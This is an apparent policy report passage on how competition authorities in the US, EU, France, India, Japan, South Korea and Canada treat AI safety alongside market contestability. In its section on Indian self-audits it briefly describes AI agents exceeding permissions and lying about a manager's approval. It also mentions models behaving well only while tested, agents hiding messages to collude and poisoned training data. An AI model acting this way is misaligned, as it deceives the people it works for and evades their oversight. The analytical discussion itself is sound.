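The Hugging Face attack fits the deception test more easily. If a lab had told customers that it ran dangerous tests only in sealed environments, its incident records would show whether this was true, so it makes sense that the agency asked for those records along with marketing materials. In an unfairness case, the agency would have to show that the break-in injured consumers, such as people whose data was on the platform, and not only Hugging Face.

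### Competition analysis and consumer protection compared

The FTC enforces both competition and consumer protection law, so it could in theory examine one failed safety test in two different ways.

| | Competition analysis | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does a deal or practice weaken competition? | Did a firm mislead consumers or injure them unfairly? |
| When a failed safety test matters | When it affects how firms compete, for example because buyers move to a safer model | When the lab misled consumers about it, or it caused them an injury they could not avoid |
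| Importance of the number of labs | Central | Slight |
| Typical outcome of a successful case | The agency blocks or changes a deal, or ends a practice | An order changes how one firm behaves |

Suppose a lab cuts its testing from three months to one to launch before a rival. A competition analyst might count the earlier launch as a benefit, because customers get a new product sooner. A consumer lawyer would ask what the lab had promised about testing. If the lab had promised nothing and the model hurt nobody, neither would have much of a case, even if the lab had come close to a disaster.

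This is a serious gap for frontier risk, because the aim is to prevent the first severe accident. A rule against deception can even discourage labs from publishing detailed safety promises, because the FTC can enforce those promises and a lab that says little is safer from legal action. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring labs to publish their safety practices.

Consumer protection law still has a large advantage here. It applies to a lab's own conduct, so the FTC can pursue a careless lab without deciding how many labs the market should have. A first violation usually leads to an order, and civil penalties follow if the firm breaks it. In data security cases, the agency has often required 20 years of regular outside assessments. A similar order covering how a lab contains its AI agents might be the closest the FTC could come to safety regulation with its existing powers.

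The last condition of the unfairness test can make contestability relevant again. A start-up with weak safeguards on its open-weight model could argue that lower prices and new competition outweigh the injuries the model causes. To decide the case, the FTC would then have to weigh safety against competition, which neither its staff nor the CMA has done in a study.

The public may also learn less from the investigation than it did from the partnership study. The FTC can publish much of what it learns in a 6(b) study, but the documents it subpoenas usually stay confidential unless a case goes to court. A 6(b) study of safety incidents would let the agency compel evidence and report publicly on it, and the agency seems legally free to start one.

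### The five questions for the US

The partnership study mentions no safety risk beyond a passing reference to harm and errors. The 2026 investigation is officially about consumers, but the incidents it covers include misalignment, as the CMA's 2023 report uses the term. Public information about the subpoenas does not show whether the agency is also looking at weapons misuse or model theft.

The FTC now treats AI safety as part of its job when it can frame the problem as harm to consumers. Its chair, Ferguson, has a broader role as co-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which, Curi reports, has announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. The force is outside the FTC, so this requirement does not show that the agency's own powers have grown.

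In the study and their statements, neither the staff nor the commissioners accept safety as a reason for concentration. The staff worry about a market with few suppliers of chips and cloud capacity, and Ferguson worries about incumbents that control smaller innovators. Walker reports that Ferguson has also accused AI firms of frightening the public to win a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Yet he shares the administration's view that companies should not release unsafe systems. These positions are compatible if he wants each lab to be responsible for its own products, without a licence or similar barrier that keeps newcomers out.

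Neither the study nor the two statements offer guidance on safety cooperation, but the staff's concerns about sensitive information could easily apply to it. For example, a cloud company's engineer who helps a lab test a model for dangerous capabilities may learn how the lab trained it, and the cloud company may be developing a competing model. The staff do not say whether a safety purpose would make such an exchange acceptable.

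The study recommends no remedies. An accompanying staff blog post lists six topics for future work, including data advantages, the cost of switching chips, cloud fees and whether cloud companies steer customers to their own models. None concerns safety, although breaking up a partnership could also change who tests and guards a lab's models. The agency is therefore most likely to contribute to safety through an order against a particular lab, and it would first have to prove its case or persuade the lab to settle.

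## How do the European Commission and the French authority deal with AI safety?

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law that deals directly with the most capable models. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Competition officials in Brussels and Paris could therefore leave frontier risk to a regulator with real powers, and they mostly did. When they raise safety or security, they often ask whether a large firm could use it as an excuse to restrict competition.

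### The Commission's staff brief

Kowalski and colleagues wrote their September 2024 brief as officials of DG Competition, the Commission's competition department. The brief shows how the people who would handle a case were thinking, though it is not binding. They drew on about 120 contributions on generative AI and on the department's inquiries into partnerships and deals to install models on new devices.

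Most of the barriers to entry the officials name are expensive inputs. At the end of 2023, buyers waited almost 12 months for Nvidia's H100 chip. The wait had since fallen to three or four months, but a chip could still cost $40,000. Data licences were too expensive for many start-ups, and experts were scarce. Running a model is also expensive because every answer uses computing power, whereas an older online service could add a user for almost nothing. The officials were less sure whether feedback from users would keep improving the leading models until rivals could no longer catch up.

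This list does not include safety rules. The CMA warned in 2023 that burdensome regulation could become a barrier to entry, and the French authority made a similar point about the AI Act in June 2024. Kowalski and colleagues cite the French work repeatedly but do not discuss that point.

They set out five theories of harm, or accounts of how a practice or merger could damage competition:

- A large firm keeps chips, cloud capacity, data or talent from its rivals, for instance through exclusive deals or by hiring away their key staff.
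- A firm with a powerful model limits choice among the products that depend on it, or ties the model to another product such as a search engine.
- Competitors make agreements that weaken the rivalry between them or let them exchange sensitive information unlawfully.
- A firm that supplies its own competitors sets prices that squeeze their margins.
- A firm buys a young competitor to protect its position.

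The warning about agreements between competitors matters most for safety, but the officials do not discuss exchanges that have a safety purpose.

The officials propose using antitrust cases, merger control and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates. The DMA can apply to generative AI if an AI company itself qualifies as a gatekeeper, or if a gatekeeper builds AI into a service that the Act already covers. The officials also favour open-source models, public supercomputers and, where appropriate, common technical standards, and they attach no safety condition to any of these.

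### Does safety count as a benefit?

EU competition law can permit a restrictive agreement if its benefits meet the conditions of Article 101(3) of the EU treaty. Kowalski and colleagues give three examples of benefits from partnerships between AI firms. The partners may combine their skills to make a new or better product, spread technical expertise across the market, or reduce costs and dependence when an input is scarce.

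The list of examples does not mention safety, but it is not exhaustive, so the omission does not rule safety out. A lab could argue that a model that resists misuse is a better product. This would be harder to argue for a chatbot that refuses to help attack a power grid than for one that gives its customers fewer wrong answers, because the refusal mostly protects people other than the customers.

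The phrase "AI safety" occurs once in the brief, in the introduction, where the officials list it with data and copyright law as a field of regulation that could affect how competition develops. Security comes up in a separate part on virtual worlds. There the officials report, but do not assess, a claim by supporters of closed systems that these systems offer better protection.

The Commission and the French authority discuss the AI Act mainly in connection with copyright. They quote its aim that no provider should gain a competitive advantage by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. The same reasoning would work well for safety, because a lab that tests carefully loses no customers by doing so if its rivals must do the same. They make this argument only for copyright, which looks like a missed opportunity.

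### The French opinion of 2024

*Opinion 24-A-05* (2024), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is longer and more formal. The authority adopted it on 28 June 2024, after about 40 stakeholders and 10 associations answered its consultation. The opinion focuses on how firms design and train models, and only incidentally covers the products consumers use.

The French authority explains that systemic risk, under the AI Act, means risk from a model's "high-impact capabilities", including effects on public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, unless their model presents a systemic risk.

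The authority expects compliance with the Act to take so much money, staff and technical effort that smaller firms may struggle to enter or grow. It also warns that large firms could use some provisions to strengthen their position. It therefore recommends that the EU's AI Office and the French body responsible for the Act prevent both outcomes. It gives no example of a large firm misusing the Act, but one might, for instance, press for a costly testing standard that it already meets.

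This recommendation concerns how officials apply the Act and would not change its text. It is reasonable, because two testing rules can offer the same protection at very different costs to a small firm. But it gives the AI Office no guidance for cases where the cheaper test is also the weaker one.

#### Open models and public computing power

On open models, the Autorité de la concurrence finds that published weights help firms adapt and deploy a model but do little for a firm that wants to train its own, which would also need the code and data. The authority ends this discussion with a security warning much like the CMA's, giving child sexual abuse material and disinformation as examples of what malicious users could produce.

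Together, the two findings weaken the case for releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, because a release brings fewer new developers than its supporters may hope but still helps criminals. The authority does not draw this conclusion. When it returns to the risks of open-source models, it discusses restrictive licences and the danger that users come to depend on a model whose developer later limits access. It would also like the industry to have more precise criteria for openness, so that firms can compete on it. Vague labels currently allow "open-washing", in which a developer makes a model sound more open than it is.

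The French authority supports public supercomputers as an alternative to the large cloud companies, and wants to open them to private firms for a fee and under certain conditions. France's Jean Zay machine was due to gain 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, while Meta trained Llama 3 on two clusters of about 24,000 chips each. Jean Zay also has to serve many projects, so opening it to companies would hardly have created another frontier lab. Companies could still use it to fine-tune existing models, which can remove the models' safeguards.

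Researchers who use the public machines free of charge must contribute to open science, for example by publishing their work. The summary of recommendations does not specify what conditions private firms would have to meet. These could fairly easily include a security check for large training runs.

#### Security as an excuse

Several stakeholders told the Autorité de la concurrence that major companies abuse privacy rules or security concerns to keep third parties away from user data. The authority takes the privacy part of this complaint seriously. In 2023, it and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, jointly declared that some privacy policies raise the question of whether firms use privacy arguments for anticompetitive purposes.

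The French authority penalises firms that claim to be protecting their intellectual property but go further than legitimate protection requires. It does not extend this rule to security, though the rule would work well there. Suppose a cloud company refuses to rent 10,000 chips to a young lab that has no plan for protecting its model's weights. If the company requires such a plan from every customer and from its own developers, the refusal looks like a genuine precaution. If it requires one only from rivals, officials have good reason to suspect a pretext.

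### The joint statement of July 2024

Leaders of the Commission, the CMA, the US Department of Justice and the FTC also issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It lists three principles that generally help competition: fair dealing, choice and interoperability (the ability of different firms' products to work together).

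On interoperability, the authorities add that any claims that it "requires sacrifices to privacy and security will be closely scrutinized". The word "safety" does not appear in the statement, but this sentence is the best indication of how they would receive a safety argument from a large firm, since such arguments will often be about security. For example, a phone maker that shuts out a rival's AI agent is likely to argue that the agent could leak the owner's messages or act on a stranger's hidden instructions.

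Even under close scrutiny, a firm with test results and a narrow restriction could persuade an authority, but it should expect to produce the evidence. This scepticism is understandable, because a dominant firm profits from keeping rivals out whether or not they are dangerous. But Vestager and colleagues promise no similar scrutiny of claims that opening a system is harmless, even though a rival that wants access has a commercial reason to play down the risks.

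The authorities treat security as worth protecting in their passage on consumers, where they warn that firms can undermine people's "privacy, security, and autonomy" by using their data deceptively or unfairly to train models. They also want to act before competition problems become "entrenched or irreversible". People who worry about frontier risk make much the same argument for acting early on dangerous models.

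The statement shows an attitude its signatories shared in 2024, but it has no legal force, and a firm could not rely on it in a case today. Vestager, Khan and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department have all left their posts since signing it.

### Who reconciles safety with competition?

The EU divides the work by subject. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. DG Competition enforces antitrust and merger law alongside national authorities such as the French one. The Commission also enforces the DMA, which is meant to keep digital markets contestable and fair. Because the Commission holds all three sets of powers, conflicts between them should be easier to settle than conflicts between separate agencies.

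The brief contains no method for settling conflicts between AI safety and contestability. Suppose a dominant cloud company refuses to offer a rival's model because its own tests suggest the model helps users make a pathogen. If the AI Office has the model withdrawn, the conflict disappears, since nobody can demand access to a product no longer on the market. Until then, the company has to defend its refusal to competition officials, who will find nothing in the brief about how much weight to give such tests.

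EU law provides one way to put safety ahead of contestability. Under Article 10 of the DMA, the Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a particular duty on grounds of public health or public security, and it must review the exemption at least once a year. The pathogen example could plausibly qualify, but only if a DMA duty required the access. The exemption does not apply in ordinary antitrust cases.

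The AI Act requires national authorities that supervise AI products to report to competition authorities every year on anything they have found that may matter for competition law. It does not require competition officials to report signs of danger they come across while examining, say, a lab's contracts. The French authority's recommendation to the AI Office is similarly one-sided, since it would have the safety regulator look after competition. Requiring both sides to share information would add little work and would help the AI Office learn about risks that firms have not reported.

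### Access for rival AI assistants

The first European cases about AI assistants concern access to users. According to Kowalski and colleagues, DG Competition was looking into Google's agreements in 2024 to install its small model Gemini Nano on phones made by Samsung and others. The concern was that the agreements would make it harder for other developers to get their models onto those devices.

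In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta, whose new terms kept rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp while Meta's own assistant remained available. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy the same month, and in February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures. Meta argued that the chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them. Because this argument was about capacity, the dispute did not initially test how the Commission would treat a safety defence.

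A security defence is more likely to arise under the DMA. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. The DMA lets a gatekeeper limit such access to protect the integrity of its system, provided that the limits are strictly necessary and proportionate and that the gatekeeper justifies them. The Commission's review of the DMA, which began in 2025, included a separate consultation on AI.

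The French Autorité de la concurrence had suggested a different use of the DMA in its 2024 opinion. It asked the Commission to consider designating companies as gatekeepers for the cloud services that give customers access to many developers' models. The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. Designation could help small labs reach customers, but it would also make it more important to know when a cloud company may refuse a model it considers unsafe.

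In December 2025 the French authority published a study of AI and energy, and Mondaq's *French Competition Authority's New Thinking* describes access to energy and its use as key parameters of competition between AI providers. In July 2026 the authority published an opinion on AI agents, for which it built its own agents. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The authority called for quick action on data access, interoperability and default placement, meaning which agent a device or service offers first.

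Like the CMA, the authority wants users to be able to move from one agent to another. BTW Media reports that it also wants open standards to be governed transparently and collaboratively. These recommendations are not binding. They could improve safety if they let people leave an agent that behaves badly, but the new provider would have to protect the old agent's history, which may contain passwords, medical details and private messages.

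### The five questions for the EU and France

The table covers the Commission's staff brief and the French opinion of 2024.

| Question | Commission staff | French authority |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of safety? | "AI safety" in general, without examples | Misuse of open models, national security, and systemic risk as the AI Act defines it |
| Is safety their own task? | No, they treat it as separate regulation | No, but the authority advises the AI Office on applying the AI Act |
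| Is safety a reason for concentration? | They do not raise the argument | It worries that safety rules could strengthen large firms |
| May rivals cooperate on safety? | A general warning about agreements and information exchange | Its section on collusion deals with algorithms |
| Which remedies? | Existing competition law, the DMA, and support for open models and public computing power | Much the same, plus care in applying the AI Act and more openness about investments |

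Both sets of officials regard a market with few suppliers as a danger, and neither considers whether fewer labs might be easier to supervise. Vestager and colleagues come close to a safety argument against concentration when they fear that a few companies could gain "outsized influence over the future development of these tools". They mean that those companies could limit or steer innovation to their own advantage. Someone worried about frontier risk might add that the same companies would decide how much danger everyone else has to accept.

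Both sets of officials also examined OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Kowalski and colleagues report a preliminary conclusion that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, even with an observer's seat on the board. The Autorité de la concurrence saw Microsoft's part in the affair as a sign that a minority investor can have more influence than its formal rights suggest. In merger control, officials must decide whether such influence amounts to control. Even influence that falls short of control matters for safety, because a board that depends on an investor's computing power may find it hard to delay a model the investor wants to sell.

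## How do India, Japan, South Korea and Canada deal with AI safety?

People and companies in India, Japan, South Korea and Canada mostly use frontier models built by foreign labs. These countries' competition authorities are therefore studying an industry whose leading developers they have little power over. India's authority has proposed that companies audit their own AI systems for harm to competition. This closely resembles a safety measure, but its value for safety depends on how much the faults that harm competition have in common with those that make a system unsafe.

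### Who carried out the Indian study

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) published its *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* on 6 October 2025. It had a business school, the Management Development Institute in Gurgaon, gather and analyse the evidence. The institute reviewed earlier research and commercial databases, and collected answers from 106 respondents through surveys, interviews and group discussions. Fifty develop or research AI, 30 are companies that use it, and 11 are experts in competition law. The rest are five suppliers of data, hardware or cloud services, five AI development platforms, four investors and one industry association.

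The percentages are less reliable than they look because the groups are so small. For example, 37% of start-ups named AI-assisted collusion as a concern. That would be 15 companies in a group of 41, the size that fits nearly all the start-up figures. The study also finds that only 3% of start-ups work on foundation models, which can only be one company in a group of at most 50. The survey is useful evidence of what worries Indian firms that build applications on other people's models, but it provides almost no evidence about how labs test models before release.

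The CCI does not take responsibility for the accuracy of the data or the inferences drawn from them, but it commits itself to the action plan. The proposals are therefore a better guide to its views than the survey.

### Eight layers of the industry

The study divides the industry into layers, from raw data up to the chatbot a customer uses.

| Layer | What firms do there | What the study found |
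|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect, clean and label data | Appen has 23.4% of the Indian market, Amazon 19.2%, Google 15.3% |
| Computing and infrastructure | Supply chips and cloud capacity | Amazon has 32.6% of Indian cloud services, Microsoft 20.8%, Google 11.5% |
| Development | Write and train algorithms | 88% of start-ups use machine learning, 66% large language models |
| Foundation models | Pre-train general models | Google has 18 models, Meta 11, Microsoft 9, OpenAI 7 |
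| AI models | Fine-tune models for particular uses | 76% of start-ups build on open-source technology |
| Release and deployment | Put models into service and update them | Still at an early stage in India |
| User interaction | Run chatbots and recommendation systems | Many Indian start-ups |
| Governance and orchestration | Coordinate, monitor and check AI systems | Growing, with a few firms that sell safety testing |

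Indian firms are strong in AI applications but weak in the layers closer to the hardware. By one estimate in the study, about 80% of Indian large language models build on existing foundation models. Exceptions include Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, which has released an open-source model for ten Indian languages and English.

Like the CMA's count of new releases, the count of foundation models says little about who leads: OpenAI comes only fourth.

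### What worries the CCI

The CCI covers algorithmic collusion in the most detail. Some pricing algorithms only watch rivals' prices and help human conspirators keep to their deal. Others come from one supplier that serves many competing shops. Signalling algorithms respond to the market by statistical rules, while self-learning ones learn by trial and error what earns the most, and both may raise prices without any agreement. The CCI cites a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning programs in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level, and a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms.

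Opaque systems make this harder to police, because even the programmer may be unable to explain why a price went up. Start-ups complain that they depend on large companies' models without knowing how these work or what they will cost next year, and that a change to the underlying model can force them to rebuild their product.

When asked about barriers to entry, 68% of start-ups named the quality or quantity of data, 61% the cost of cloud services, 61% the shortage of talent, 59% the cost of computing facilities and 56% funding. Only 12% named suppliers' intellectual property. The study gives no figure for regulation as a barrier, so the survey neither supports nor undermines the British and French worry that safety rules could keep small firms out.

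The CCI thinks partnerships can help firms obtain scarce inputs, but warns that exclusive partnerships may cut rivals off from those inputs. Even a non-exclusive partnership can trap a customer if switching is expensive.

### Where safety appears in the Indian study

The study's introduction describes the government's IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth 103 billion rupees over five years. Its "Safe & Trusted AI" part is to include an AI Safety Institute. India therefore divides the work as Britain does, with safety as a task for the government. The chapter on competition does not discuss AI safety.

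Elsewhere the subject comes up in passing. The study states that closed models "provide better security, reliability and dedicated customer support", while open ones foster innovation and collaboration. It gives no evidence for the difference in security, and "security" here seems to mean that of a business customer's system, so the sentence would give a lab little support for keeping a dangerous model's weights private.

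The study also suggests that companies with responsible AI practices, covering privacy, security and bias, can win the trust of customers and regulators and thereby gain an advantage over competitors. This gives them little incentive to prevent misuse, because the victims of misuse are seldom their customers. The governance layer includes a small market for safety products. The Indian start-up AiEnsured, for example, sells a suite of tests for AI products, and more competition among such testers would presumably make testing cheaper.

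The study's survey of foreign laws touches on the kind of misuse that worries frontier safety researchers, noting that Australia's Cybercrime Act could cover AI-written malware and large cyberattacks. The passage on the EU's AI Act explains the four risk levels for AI systems, from minimal to unacceptable. It leaves out the separate duties for models with systemic risk, so an Indian official who relied on it would miss the part of the Act that applies to frontier labs.

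#### Cooperation between developers

The study welcomes alliances between firms, researchers and policymakers in general terms, but its competition analysis does not discuss joint work on safety. However, its account of Indian law points to a risk for anyone who organises such work. Since a 2023 amendment, a party outside the trade can be liable for a cartel if it takes part, or intends to take part, in furthering the agreement, an arrangement known as a hub-and-spoke cartel. The CCI is concerned with AI pricing platforms, but the wording could also cover a safety body that passed one lab's launch dates to another.

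The CCI also recounts a European case about Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system that told travel agents it was capping discounts at 3%. Agents who knew of the message, kept using the system and did not distance themselves from the cap could be liable even if they never replied. A lab that hears a rival's release plans in a safety meeting would be wise to object immediately.

### Could a self-audit find safety faults?

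The Competition Commission of India (CCI) wants companies to check their AI systems for anti-competitive effects and has published a non-binding guidance note with checklists. According to Economic Laws Practice's *Competition Update* (2025), a company should document how its AI systems make decisions, regularly review their outputs for accidental collusion and look for unintended price discrimination. Fox Mandal's *CCI Pushes for AI Self-Audits to Safeguard Competition* adds that the checks cover a system's creation, use and monitoring, and that the company should make clear who is responsible. Outlook Business' *Why India's Antitrust Agency Has Its Eyes On AI* also mentions tracing the source of training data. In March 2026, the CCI's chair, Ravneet Kaur, said that boards and managers should look for "hidden anti-competitive outcomes" (Lokmat Times, *CCI issues guidance note advising enterprises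 to conduct self-audits on AI tools*).

An online grocer might use an AI agent to set prices and negotiate with suppliers. A reviewer auditing a month of the agent's decisions might see that its prices follow a competitor's suspiciously closely, which is the fault the audit is meant to find. In the same records, the reviewer could also happen to find safety faults, such as the agent logging into a supplier's account without permission or telling a supplier that a manager had approved a deal when no manager had.

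Reviewing real decisions has an advantage over laboratory testing. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, but it is harder to keep this up through months of ordinary work. This advantage is limited because agents can hide information in harmless-looking messages, as the experiment in the CMA's blog post on collusion showed.

The audit would do very little about the most severe risks. The grocer's records would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether a thief could copy its weights from the lab. The grocer also can't trace the model's training data, because it did not train the model. In the study's survey, 78% of firms that use AI rely on other companies' products, so most audits would not reach the people who could fix a dangerous model.

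A lab that audited itself under the same guidance could learn more. For instance, tracing its training data may uncover material that an attacker planted to give the model a hidden behaviour. But the lab would still need separate tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model that doesn't harm competition can still be very useful to a terrorist.

*Re-Examining Competition In The Age Of AI* (Shivadass, 2026) argues that without independent audits or binding disclosure, self-regulation may become "a signalling mechanism rather than a substantive constraint". The paper is about competition, but the point applies at least as strongly to safety, because a company that records a serious fault creates evidence against itself and so has a reason to look less carefully.

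Economic Laws Practice views the audits more favourably. The firm compares them with the self-regulation that the CCI proposed for e-commerce in 2020. It sees them as an addition to enforcement, and one that depends on regular internal review. It also reports that the CCI's digital markets division has a core team of seven. A team that size could inspect a handful of audits a year and would need outside experts to judge safety. The think tank that the CCI plans to set up could supply some of those experts.

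The simplest improvement would be to add a few safety questions to the checklists, such as whether the system has ever exceeded its permissions and who can switch it off. Companies that already review their agents' decisions could answer these with almost no extra work.

### Transparency, computing power and data

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) encourages companies to tell the people they deal with how they use AI in decisions. A shopper who learns that an algorithm set her price can then shop elsewhere, but this kind of disclosure doesn't cover the model's dangerous capabilities, which only the lab can disclose.

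To lower barriers to entry, the CCI asks the government to give start-ups, small firms and research institutions dedicated access to computing power. It also suggests repositories of high-quality, non-personal data. Economic Laws Practice finds the repository proposal vague, because the CCI does not explain who would control the repositories or whether they would hold the proprietary data that start-ups lack. The firm adds that the CCI overlooks barriers the government created, such as import restrictions on hardware.

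Limiting the repositories to non-personal data protects privacy, but it does not exclude data that could be dangerous, such as genetic data on viruses. Whoever runs the repositories would have to decide which datasets need tighter access.

### Does the study rely on dated standards?

Abhineet Nayyar of IT for Change criticises the CCI's study in ProMarket, the University of Chicago Stigler Center's publication. He argues that the CCI puts prices and traditional consumer welfare ahead of structural problems such as technical lock-in, unequal bargaining power and the concentration of data. He also objects that the CCI would wait for proof of harm before acting. He prefers the draft Digital Competition Bill of 2024, which would impose duties on large digital companies in advance. The government has not introduced the bill in Parliament.

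The study's text does not support the first part of this criticism. Its chapter on competition opens with the problems that Nayyar says the study neglects: data flowing back from start-ups to the cloud companies that serve them, unequal bargaining power, and the danger that users will be unable to leave one company's ecosystem for another. Nayyar also writes that Nvidia holds 88% of the Indian market for graphics processors, but the study gives this as a global share.

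His argument about emphasis is stronger. The five cases in the study's section on collusion all concern prices or fees. Two arise from the same trade in posters on Amazon, and none involves a foundation model. He is also right about remedies. The CCI describes a concentrated industry but mostly proposes voluntary audits, voluntary transparency, workshops and the use of existing law.

Acting earlier, as Nayyar wants, would not by itself make frontier models safer. The draft bill would protect rivals and users from unfair treatment, but a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. If the bill gave rivals a right of access to a large company's systems, India would need an exception for genuine security risks, as the EU has.

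### The reports from Japan, South Korea and Canada

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) published its first report on generative AI on 6 June 2025. It had received 712 comments and interviewed about 50 stakeholders, according to its paper for the OECD. The paper refers to generative AI "in a sound manner for the social economy", which could include safety but doesn't commit the JFTC to anything specific. Clifford Chance's *JFTC Publishes Interim Report on Generative AI, Identifying Potential Antitrust Issues* (2025) identifies tying and restrictions on access as the main concerns.

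Security is more likely to matter in the JFTC's newer work. *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds* (Sakamaki, 2026) reports that an April 2026 survey report raises concerns about how large technology companies build generative AI into phone operating systems. Phone makers are likely to raise security as a defence, which Japan's law on smartphone software already takes into account. The Indian study describes the law as aiming to open these markets to competition "while ensuring security".

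The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) surveyed some 50 companies for its report of 17 December 2024 and plans closer oversight of data practices and partnerships (Lee, 2024, *KFTC flags AI competition concerns, plans deeper dive into data, partnerships*). The risk to people that it examines is the mass collection of their data, a privacy concern that has little to do with loss of control or weapons. Asia Business Daily's *Government Reviews Possibility of AI Data Collection Restrictions* reports that the KFTC was considering legal rules for cases in which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft harm consumers through such collection. In a paper for the OECD based on the same study, the KFTC describes its challenge as keeping competition fair while maintaining innovation in AI, and does not include safety in that description.

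On 27 January 2025, Canada's Competition Bureau (2025) published a summary of its consultation, which received 28 submissions from large technology companies, consumer groups and others. The summary's title ends with "What We Heard", so a remark about safety in it would be weak evidence of the Bureau's own opinion. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Bureau issues report on artificial intelligence and competition* lists large investments by incumbents and anti-competitive uses of AI among the main themes. Baker McKenzie's *Canada* adds that the Bureau sees a need to balance the interests of incumbents and start-ups, and may need new ways to enforce the law.

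Canada's government had put safety in a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, just before the Bureau published its summary. The Indian study still presents the bill as a proposal.

### The five questions for the four countries

| Question | India | Japan | South Korea | Canada |
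|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of safety? | Security, privacy and bias, with misuse in passing | Unconfirmed | Harm to consumers from data collection | Unconfirmed |
| Is safety its own task? | No, the study describes it as work for the government | Unconfirmed | Only as consumer protection, on present evidence | The government put it in a separate bill, now lapsed |
| Is safety a reason for concentration? | The study does not argue this, and treats concentration as a risk | Unconfirmed, but it worries about restricted access | Unconfirmed, but it worries about a few dominant firms | Unconfirmed |
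| May rivals cooperate on safety? | No specific guidance in the competition chapter | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Which remedies? | Self-audits, transparency, wider access to computing power and data | Existing law, including an investigation of Microsoft | Closer oversight and possible rules on data | Possibly new enforcement approaches |

### Why a country that buys frontier models may see things differently

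If weak competition between labs added $1 billion a year to what Indian companies pay for AI, nearly all of the extra profit would go to foreign shareholders, leaving India as a whole about $1 billion poorer. When American companies overpay an American lab, much of the money stays in the country as profits, wages and taxes. A competition authority that looks only at customers would object equally in both countries, but a government deciding whether safety justifies having few labs would face a larger national loss in India than in the United States.

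Dependence on foreign labs is a further disadvantage for India. A foreign lab can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change it without consulting anyone in India, and a foreign government can order it to. The Indian study reports that India's government wants home-grown foundation models to reduce this dependence, above all in healthcare, agriculture and public administration. The study does not examine whether new developers would be as careful as existing ones.

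A country that buys AI models from abroad has at least as much interest in safety as the labs' home country. A model trained in California can help a fraudster in Mumbai or disable a hospital in Seoul, but neither government can send inspectors to the lab, so both have to rely on the home country's rules. A buyer country might reasonably prefer three well-supervised foreign labs to ten unsupervised ones. It also earns little from a race between labs, which could make it more willing than the home country to support strict international rules.

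Indian competition policy will hardly change the number of frontier labs, because an Indian start-up that gets cheaper computing power will usually fine-tune somebody else's model. For India, safety and contestability therefore conflict mainly over open models. Three quarters of the start-ups in the study build on open-source technology, and a foreign safety rule that kept the best models' weights private would hurt them far more than Google. Indian officials have good reason to ask for strong evidence of danger before they support such a rule.

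A large buyer still has some power over safety. India could require companies that sell AI to its government to provide test results and incident reports, which would need no Indian frontier lab and no change in competition law. South Korea also has influence as a supplier, because its companies make memory chips that AI data centres depend on. The KFTC also reviews mergers between AI chip makers, as it explains in another paper for the OECD. Canada develops models as well as buying them, since the Toronto company Cohere trains its own for business customers.

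## Is safety a good reason to accept fewer frontier developers?

None of the competition authorities accepts safety as a reason for having few frontier labs, but none argues against the idea at length. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, cite reports from the Portuguese, French, British and Japanese authorities and find that none systematically examined how competition and AI safety affect each other. Economists and safety researchers have done most of the work on this question, much of it with mathematical models.

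The case for fewer labs assumes that rivalry pushes labs to cut safety work, that fewer rivals would mean less pressure, and that the remaining labs would respond by doing more safety work. The first assumption has decent support. The second is true mainly when the lost rivals were close competitors, and the third is doubtful unless regulators or courts make carelessness expensive.

### Does rivalry make labs cut safety work?

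Testing takes time, and a lab that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Felstead (2025) starts from the same worry in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quoting the warning in OpenAI's charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

Recent behaviour fits this account. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger limits. Some cited conditions that depend on what competitors do. This is useful evidence, although a company that wanted to drop its pledge anyway could also use competition as an excuse.

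*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test of the same idea on people, in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Unlike labs, the players had no safety team and no reputation to protect, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to cut safety than of how often labs give in to it.

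The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking, and uses early commercial aviation as a comparison. Airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety to keep their fares competitive. In 1990, the economist Nancy Rose tested the link between profits and safety using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. However, low profits can have causes other than competition, such as bad management.

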